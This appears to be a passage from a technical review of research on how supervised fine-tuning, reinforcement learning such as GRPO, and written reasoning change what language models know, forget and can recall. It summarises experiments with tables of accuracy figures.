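The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. It predicts that if half the examples are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the run with that mixture, accuracy fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

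The effect is clearer when each training set is drawn from a single level. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set and on its highly known questions.

| Training facts | All questions, best stopping point (%) | All questions, 50 passes (%) | Highly known, best stopping point (%) | Highly known, 50 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
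| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, the model failed 44% of the questions that it had previously answered correctly under all ten prompts. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven relations that were absent from training, compared with 14 points on the relations that were included. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could therefore make it worse at naming a company's founder.

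Stopping training early avoided most of the harm. At the best stopping point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference, because the model had not yet learned most of them. In long runs, removing them prevented most of the decline. Gekhman and colleagues point out that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, since each may have a different best stopping point.

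The best training set consisted of facts the model maybe knew. Compared with training on highly known facts, it raised accuracy on maybe-known test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other test questions. All the training sets had the same question format, so this gain is evidence against the strongest form of the superficial alignment hypothesis.

The experiment used one base model and short answers, and 50 passes is far more than most instruction tuning involves. The experiment also doesn't show why the model stopped giving right answers. The model might have learned to guess in general, or the new facts might have interfered with the old ones.

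### Forgetting and how to prevent it

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that learning the new facts interferes with what the model already knows. They repeated the experiment with Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts for training and other highly known facts for testing. In the smallest model, accuracy on the test facts reached 93% within two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left out the unknown facts.

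They also tried training only part of the network. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and, according to earlier research, store many factual associations.

| What was trained | New facts learned (%) | Known training facts (%) | Known test facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
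| Attention layers only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Whole network, known facts only | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers taught the model to answer in the right format and preserved its old facts, but it learned almost no new ones. For cases where new facts are wanted, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions:

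L = L_SFT + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)

With λ set to 1, accuracy on the known test facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well.

The remedies also helped on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, though the problem was smaller there. Standard fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 2.6 points below the base model and 7.4 points below the peak across all runs. Self-distillation left it 3.1 points above the base model.

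To investigate the cause, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented facts that assigned places to countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely, but its score on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, compared with 0 to 4 points with random labels at every scale. With 10,000 facts, the score fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points for four sets of names that ranged from random to realistic. The drop was larger when the base model's internal states for the names more closely resembled those for real cities.

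A simplified model of memory explains why similarity matters. It represents each subject by a vector k and each answer by a vector u. A training step on a new subject j with answer a changes the score of answer y for an old subject h by:

Δs_y(h) = η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

Here η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets denote inner products, which are large when two vectors point in similar directions. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. A random label has a vector unlike Milan's, so teaching the model that label's country barely changes its answer for Milan.

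These results are strong evidence for interference and against the idea that the model runs out of capacity. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it learns to guess. A model could learn to guess only when a name resembles those it guessed about in training, and then random labels would do little harm to its answers to questions about real cities. Kaplan and colleagues also accept that some of the lost facts may still be in the weights, with only the model's ability to retrieve them damaged.

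### Training only on what the model can recall

Filtering is harder for ordinary instruction data, where one response may contain dozens of facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) therefore filters individual claims with a method called Recall Rewrite.

1. A GPT model splits each training response into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge.
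2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get one that contradicts it.
4. The GPT model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

They applied this to 3,468 crowd-written prompts and responses from Open Assistant. For Qwen3-4B, 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge passed. They then asked the tuned models to describe 500 varied entities and write biographies of 500 people, and checked the claims against web or Wikipedia evidence. Compared with tuning on the original responses, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2% for the entities and from 36.0% to 56.2% for the biographies.

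The number of supported claims in the model's biographies also fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model declined to write 252 of the 500 biographies, up from 4. Its combined score, which counts a refusal as fully supported, rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but refusals account for 50.4 of the 76.4 points.

Another test kept the numbers of answers and refusals in the training data fixed and varied only which claims the answers kept. With only known claims, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported. This fell to 39.5% when half the claims were known and 39.1% when none were, so a half-unknown mixture did about as much harm as an entirely unknown one. The model trained only on known claims also declined to write 214 biographies, compared with 13 for the model trained on the mixture and 4 for the one trained on unknown claims. Much of its advantage may therefore come from skipping people it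 knew little about.

Becker and colleagues ran the same tests on public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of its post-training, and on two versions they tuned from the same base model.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Entities: claims supported (%) | Biographies: claims supported (%) | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 77.9 | 30.7 | 4,638 | 9 |
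| Official, after DPO | 76.6 | 45.7 | 5,230 | 200 |
| Official, after correctness rewards | 78.5 | 51.8 | 4,860 | 229 |
| SFT on Open Assistant | 77.9 | 37.3 | 5,347 | 3 |
| SFT with Recall Rewrite | 82.7 | 47.3 | 3,730 | 120 |

The share of supported claims in the biographies rose by 21 points between the first official checkpoint and the last, but this doesn't show that the later stages added facts. The largest rise came with DPO, when the model began to decline 200 of the biographies. The average number of supported claims in those it still wrote rose from about 9 to 17, which is consistent with skipping obscure people, though longer responses could also have contributed. The share hardly changed for the entities, where the model declined at most 29 of 500 at any stage. Recall Rewrite did better than every official checkpoint on the entities and worse than the final one on the biographies.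 The official checkpoints were trained on different and much larger data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

### False statements that correctness rewards reinforce

Later training stages can also teach a model falsehoods, including ones it made up itself. In reinforcement learning with correctness rewards, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, but the update makes the whole response more likely, including the reasoning. A model might state in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and still be rewarded for naming Everest as the highest mountain, which would reinforce the false statement too.

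Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested the effect in six open models, using questions about stories and trivia. They extracted false statements from rewarded responses and made each one an option in a four-option multiple-choice question. After the update that rewarded a statement, models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements they made on questions outside the training set. Whether the model had retracted the statement later in its reasoning made almost no difference.

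The effect was strongest on hard questions. This may be because the training algorithm, GRPO, weights each response by subtracting the average reward for all responses to the same question from its own reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.65, but if seven are right, each gets about 0.38. Training therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct response.

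A small drift penalty reduced the effect only slightly, from 5.66 to 5.14 points on the story questions. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it after the update. Picking a false statement from a list doesn't mean a model would produce it unprompted, but the false statements also became more probable given the original questions.

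### Storing a fact and being able to retrieve it

Training can also store a fact in a form that ordinary questions don't retrieve. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Because the people were invented, the researchers knew exactly what information about them the training data contained. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of this design in which no fact can be derived from another, so it tests recall separately from reasoning.

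After pretraining, Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. In the last row of the table, the questions about the first half were part of pretraining instead.

| Pretraining text for each person | Questions about the other half answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7 |
| Five biographies with different wording, in the same order | 41 |
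| One biography with its sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five biographies with different wording and order | 96.6 |
| One biography, with questions about half the people mixed in | 86.6 |

The models trained on a single biography had memorised it almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. Even a larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times could not answer questions about the other half with any of the fine-tuning settings the researchers tried.

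Classifiers trained on the models' internal states suggest why. If a biography always mentions the employer fifth, a model can predict it from all the preceding text without linking it to the person's name. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time before the token immediately preceding it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies per person, accuracy was close to 100% before the text had mentioned any of the facts. A question gives the model only the name, so the model can answer only if it has linked the fact to the name.

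The single-biography models did store the facts by the definition used here, since they can produce them when given the start of the biography. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap in much larger models, which sometimes completed a Wikipedia passage correctly but failed a plain question about it. Well-known facts appear online in many wordings, so the problem should mainly affect facts that appear in the pretraining data only once or always in the same wording.

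Allen-Zhu and Li varied how the models were first trained on the facts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, instead varied what the model had learned beforehand. They first trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 1,000 invented country-capital pairs. One copy was trained only on statements such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new pairs, all written as statements.

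Given the start of the statement, the two copies completed it correctly 99.5% and 99.7% of the time. Given a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy never produced the capital, while the second did 97.7% of the time. The first copy stayed at zero even when its training on the new facts was four times as long. Earlier training on wrong capitals or on currencies also helped, giving accuracies of 63.9% and 90.0% on the list entry.

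The difference seems to lie in the model's internal state just before it answers. When Jang and colleagues replaced that state in the first copy with the one produced by the statement, accuracy on the list entry rose from zero to 96.3%, so the fact was already in the weights. The benefit of practice was uneven, and accuracy on "X's capital is" rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. Models with more pretraining may need less practice, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could already answer the list form 60.3% of the time.

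Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied prompts that indicate the kind of fact wanted only through examples. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model must infer that it should give a country. They trained a two-layer network on artificial text giving eight kinds of fact about each of 256 subjects. It learned the facts but scored close to zero on such prompts. After fine-tuning on half of the subjects, it could answer such prompts about the other half too. Fine-tuning had taught it no facts about that half, so it must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already stored.

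These experiments help explain why instruction tuning on unrelated tasks can improve a model's trivia score. Training a model to answer one set of questions can enable it to retrieve other facts, if pretraining stored them in a usable form.

### When fine-tuning adds usable facts

Fine-tuning can store new facts, since Kaplan and colleagues' model reproduced 94.6% of the ones it was trained on. But they tested it with the same questions they had used in training. A fact is more useful if the model can also produce it when the question is worded differently.

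In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested this with three instruction-tuned models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 9,600 questions and answers about either engineering documents or biomedical articles published after the models' release. They asked 512 reworded questions about the same facts and counted an answer as correct if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. Accuracy rose by 15.2 percentage points on average. Each training example appeared only once, so longer training might have raised accuracy further.

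The gain was much smaller than the loss on five general benchmarks, where scores fell by an average of 28.1 points. One model gained 21 points on the biomedical questions, but its score on IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, fell from 71% to 9%. The training answers were short, and the models began to answer everything briefly. When asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one model wrote a single sentence, and the median response to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20.

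MMLU scores, however, fell by only 0.4 points. Shi and colleagues scored this benchmark by the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. Most of the damage therefore seems to have been to how the models responded rather than to what they knew, although an average score can hide the loss of individual facts.

To reduce the loss, they had each model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning, then penalised changes to its predictions on those answers. This cut the average loss from 28.1 to 2.4 points, while the gain on the new facts stayed at 15.5. When they applied the penalty to the new factual answers instead, the loss was still 20.6 points. Self-distillation had protected old facts with a penalty on the training questions themselves, but its test questions had the same format as its training questions. This kind of penalty seems to protect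 a model mainly on prompts similar to those it covers.

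## Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Supervised fine-tuning can add facts to a model, but it can also disturb existing ones and change how the model responds. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and several experiments suggest that it does less damage and, with suitable rewards, makes stored facts easier to recall. Many comparisons change the data, the prompts or the amount of training along with the method, so researchers disagree about what causes the difference.

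### Two differences between the methods

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side. For a prompt x and a response y, they are:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y | x)], with y taken from a fixed set of responses

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) × log π(y | x)], with y sampled from π, the model in training

The advantage A(x, y) is positive if a response earns more reward than the model's other responses to the same prompt and negative if it earns less.

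SFT raises the probability of a response that a person or another model wrote, even if the model in training would almost never produce it. Reinforcement learning uses only responses the model has just produced, which researchers call on-policy data. It also directly lowers the probability of particular wrong answers, whereas SFT does so only indirectly, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1.

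Some methods have one of these features without the other, which lets researchers test them separately.

| Source of the responses | Raises right answers only | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Collected before training | SFT | DPO, SimPO |
| Sampled from the model during training | Rejection fine-tuning | PPO, GRPO |

Rejection fine-tuning samples several answers to each question, fine-tunes the model on a correct one, and repeats the process with the updated model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

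### How GRPO works

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that weights each response by comparing its reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. PPO instead trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. In GRPO, a response with reward rᵢ has this advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

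Wrong answers therefore get negative weights. In a group of five answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 if one answer is right, and −2 if four are right. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO also keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update. Let ρᵢ be the response's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The algorithm maximises the average over the group of:

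min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ)

The clip function keeps ρᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, the update stops raising the probability of a right answer once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a wrong one once it has fallen by 20%. Developers can add the drift penalty used in RLHF, but many leave it out.

### Unfamiliar inputs after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on inputs unlike the training data. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. They also tested another team's instruction-following models, trained from the same base model, on two new sets of instructions. The harder set combined several steps in one prompt. GPT-4 compared each response with a reference.

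RLHF outperformed SFT on every test set, whether the inputs were familiar or unfamiliar. A model that does better on familiar inputs can also do better on unfamiliar ones even if its performance drops just as much, so the researchers measured the drop too. It was about the same for both methods on news articles and the easier instructions. RLHF's drop was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions.

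They also sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In summarisation, this beat RLHF on Reddit posts and news. The SFT model could therefore already write summaries at least as good as the RLHF model's, and mainly lacked a way to select them. In instruction following, however, RLHF did better.

RLHF made the outputs less varied. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same text, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning, although a measure of logical contradiction showed no real difference. Initial tests on instruction following also found no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs. A stronger drift penalty, which should preserve variety in theory, reduced both quality and variety. The loss of variety could affect tests of knowledge, because repeated sampling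 produces fewer alternative answers when the samples are alike.

### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts both images and text. In one task, the model had to use the values of four playing cards to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was street navigation, with compass directions in training and commands such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test. In both tasks, the prompt stated which rule applied.

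The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or PPO, using the same computation for each. The table shows the share of card games solved and the share of correct navigation steps under the changed rules.

| Task with changed rules | Starting point (%) | After more SFT (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
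| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning with PPO always raised scores, but only by 3 to 11 points, while further SFT always lowered them. In navigation, most of the gap between the two methods came from the large drop in scores under SFT. The gains from PPO depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. In the text card game, training with a single attempt improved the score under changed rules by only 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points for ten attempts.

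Every PPO run on the card game failed without SFT first, because the checker could not reward the base model's rambling responses. But when the researchers started from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT, PPO could not restore performance under the changed rules.

### Replies that blame the data and the training

A model that scores 1.3% on navigation may still know how to navigate but keep answering "north" when the test requires "left". Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They fine-tuned models to reply "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them at test time to use 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. A Qwen model solved 98% of the puzzles in the familiar format but none when it had to use numbers.

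The researchers then displayed the new commands but accepted only the old ones, and the same model solved 93%. So it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring an instruction that had never varied in training. Replacing the four commands with random words in every training example largely fixed the problem. Harder puzzles instead required training on written reasoning as well as answers.

| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles (%) | Numbered commands (%) | Larger grid with two boxes (%) |
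|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied commands | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied commands | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused much of the failure, but weaker evidence that SFT matches reinforcement learning in general. The reasoning examples came from a model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT was copying the results of reinforcement learning. The main comparison includes no GRPO run with varied commands, and the GRPO run on a Llama model solved only 43% of even the familiar puzzles, which suggests it trained poorly.

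Short training can also make supervised fine-tuning appear to generalise less well than it does. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but gained little in some other subjects and got worse at following instructions, as earlier studies had found. With more passes, scores on several other tests dipped, recovered and ended above the base model's. For a fixed number of updates, repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

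The same study varied the training data.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

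MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that also covers many subjects. An arithmetic game contains no chemistry or biology, so the gain of almost nine points in science must come from better use of existing knowledge or from the form of the answers. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and mostly wrote longer responses. Training on long reasoning also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues show that SFT can transfer to other subjects, but their comparisons don't include reinforcement learning, so they don't show that SFT transfers as well as reinforcement learning does.

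Other researchers have tried to change SFT itself. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes closing the gap in models that take images as input by filtering the training data. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap to the loss function. If p is the probability the model gives a target token, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a token with a probability of 1% gets 50 times the weight of one with a probability of 50%. Multiplying each token's loss by its probability cancels this effect. This method outperformed standard SFT on difficult mathematics and coding tests.

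The change works badly for teaching new facts, which consist largely of tokens that the model assigns low probability to. When Shi and colleagues tested it for teaching facts to instruction-tuned models, accuracy on the new facts rose by only 2.9 points, compared with 15.2 for ordinary SFT, and the models lost slightly more general ability than they did with ordinary SFT.

### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

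Shenfeld and colleagues studied what a model loses when it learns a new task. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO and no drift penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier performance, while the SFT models lost some of theirs, most sharply after training on mathematics.

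The best predictor of this loss was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π on prompts from the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

A simple case shows why on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers share the other 0.5. Sampling from the model and keeping only acceptable answers gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. The divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log 2, or about 0.69, which is the smallest possible for a distribution that is always right. If an SFT dataset happens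 to use only B, a model that matches it has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.30. Both models would always be right, but the SFT model would have moved much further from the starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to find out which feature of reinforcement learning protects old abilities. A version of reinforcement learning that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which makes wrong answers less likely but trains on text the model did not generate, forgot about as much as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on the source of the training text. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the divergence forgot even less than reinforcement learning, and SFT on outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning.

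Other experiments give stronger evidence that forgetting depends on the training text than that it depends on the divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting after SFT on responses produced by GRPO, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. When Shi and colleagues mixed general instructions into their factual training, scores on general benchmarks fell by 3.1 points if the model had written the answers to those instructions and by 7.5 if the answers came from the dataset. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence disrupts earlier abilities, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

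### Correctness rewards and factual recall

*Beyond Reasoning* tests whether reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts, rather than only preserve its old abilities, when the model must answer immediately, with no written reasoning. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA (which includes many obscure subjects) and SimpleQA (which is difficult even for leading models). They prompted the models to answer with a single name or other entity, as briefly as possible.

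The model sampled five answers to each training question. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer in meaning, and GRPO used a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training ran for eight passes over up to 10,000 questions, with a very small drift penalty.

The researchers also removed test questions that asked for a fact in the training set. For each test question, they found the ten most similar training questions and used the Qwen model to check whether any of them asked for the same fact. This cut the Natural Questions test set from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The filter kept questions that shared only an answer or only a subject with a training question, so a model could still benefit from learning which answers are common.

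The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. The first row, labelled "Base" in the study, is for the instruction-tuned version, not a base model as this report uses the term.

| Further training | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | PopQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ("Base") | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
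| DPO | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

The other two models improved by 13 to 14 points on Natural Questions, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. PPO worked about as well as GRPO. Training on one question set also raised scores on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved. Without training, choosing the most common of 32 sampled answers barely helped.

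SFT came closer to GRPO on PopQA than on Natural Questions. On PopQA it produced three-quarters of GRPO's gain for Llama, and for Qwen the two methods were almost level (22.1% and 22.3%). Rejection fine-tuning achieved about 40% of GRPO's gain on Natural Questions, so training on the model's own text seems to help, and the researchers attribute the rest of the gain to making wrong answers less likely. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because GRPO also gives rare right answers more weight than common ones, and rejection fine-tuning became unstable on Llama and collapsed after an early peak.

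All the models had already been instruction-tuned, so GRPO may have partly restored recall that this earlier training had weakened. Some of the improvement may also come from changes in how the models phrased their answers. Human graders checked 100 answers from before GRPO and 100 from after. The Qwen judge never accepted an answer that they rejected, but it wrongly rejected 11 correct answers from before GRPO and 5 from after. In this sample, accuracy rose by 14 points under the judge's grading (from 45% to 59%) but by 8 points under human grading (from 56% to 64%). The sample is too small to correct the main results, but it suggests that the judge overstates the gain.

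The method failed on SimpleQA, where the models began at about 4% to 5% accuracy, so most groups of five answers contained no correct ones and gave GRPO nothing to reinforce. It also worked less well on Natural Questions when the researchers rewarded only answers that matched the reference text exactly. Many correct answers were worded differently and received no reward, so Llama rose to just 32.1%.

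### Answers that were already within reach

To find out whether training had added facts, the researchers measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The usual way to estimate it is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate for each question the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

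Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 100 samples are correct, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

On Natural Questions, the trained models needed only one or two samples to match what the original models achieved with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the gap had narrowed substantially. So the original models could already produce most of the answers that training recovered, and training made those answers much more probable. This supports the view that training improved access to existing knowledge rather than adding new knowledge. However, some successes at 256 samples are due to chance, because a model that picked at random among 50 plausible answers would include the right one 99% of the time.

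Results for individual questions are consistent with this. Of the test questions that the original model got wrong, GRPO corrected about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 earlier samples, and 6% to 13% of those where it had never appeared. None of the test facts were in the training set, so the model seems to have become better at recalling facts in general.

The researchers also trained models on only part of the data. Questions whose correct answers had never appeared in 128 samples from the model made up about 18% of the training set. Training on them alone gave 83% of the gain from the full set, averaged over TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Equally large sets of other questions gave 70% when the model had answered them correctly in 3 to 64 of the 128 samples, and 31% when they were easier. The percentages add up to more than 100% because each comes from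 a separate run. The 83% figure doesn't mean that the model had been unable to produce 83% of the newly correct test answers before training.

A model can learn from questions it never answered correctly in 128 samples, because a correct answer may still appear during training. An answer with a probability of 1 in 500 has a 77% chance of not appearing in 128 samples. If about 1,800 such questions were each sampled five times in each of eight passes, about 144 of the 72,000 attempts would be right even if the model never improved. Each right answer would usually be the only one in its group, so GRPO would reinforce it strongly and make it more likely on the next pass.

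### Why this is not evidence about human preferences

GRPO and PPO make rewarded outputs more likely, so the same algorithm can have different effects in RLHF than in *Beyond Reasoning*. That paper computed rewards by comparing each answer with a known correct one, whereas RLHF uses a reward model, which may score a well-written wrong answer above a correct one.

The exact-matching result shows that recall is sensitive to the choice of reward. Llama gained 16.2 points with one reward and 2.0 with the other, although both checked for correctness. The DPO result doesn't show that training on human preferences improves recall either, because the preferred answer in each pair was the reference answer and the rejected one was a common mistake, with no human judgement involved. Showing this would require a run with the same questions and algorithm but a reward model trained on human comparisons,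 which the study doesn't include.

### Written reasoning as an aid to recall

A model can also recall more of its knowledge, without any change to its weights, by reasoning in writing before it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied two Gemini models and a Qwen model whose reasoning users can switch on or off. They asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 1,000 simple questions about entities, and drew up to 100 answers to each. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it at high k. An answer that doesn't appear in 100 attempts without reasoning may therefore still be in the weights.

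Most of the questions ask for a single fact, with nothing to work out, and questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more from reasoning than the others. Gekhman and colleagues found two other explanations. One is that the extra text gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on the SimpleQA questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the length of the text mattered as well as the switch to reasoning mode. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition made the results worse, and the repeated phrase never matched real reasoning.

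The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Giving the model this short list with its reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain from reasoning. Recalling related facts can also mislead a model, since it may invent them. The researchers checked every fact by web search and found that reasoning containing a false statement was much more likely to end in a wrong answer, and that favouring attempts without false statements improved accuracy.

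The study by Calderon and colleagues also suggests that reasoning mainly helps recall. With reasoning, models recovered about half of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts that did not count as encoded.

Models don't always reason in the way that helps recall most. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models recalled more when prompted to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers improved their use of reasoning for recall. Reinforcement learning therefore helps recall through reasoning as well as in direct answers, and a reasoning model's knowledge score depends partly on how well it was trained to retrieve stored facts.

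## Facts that become harder to retrieve after post-training

The correctness rewards in *Beyond Reasoning* may partly have restored recall that instruction tuning had weakened. Checking this requires comparing a base model with its tuned version question by question, because the average score can stay the same while individual answers change.

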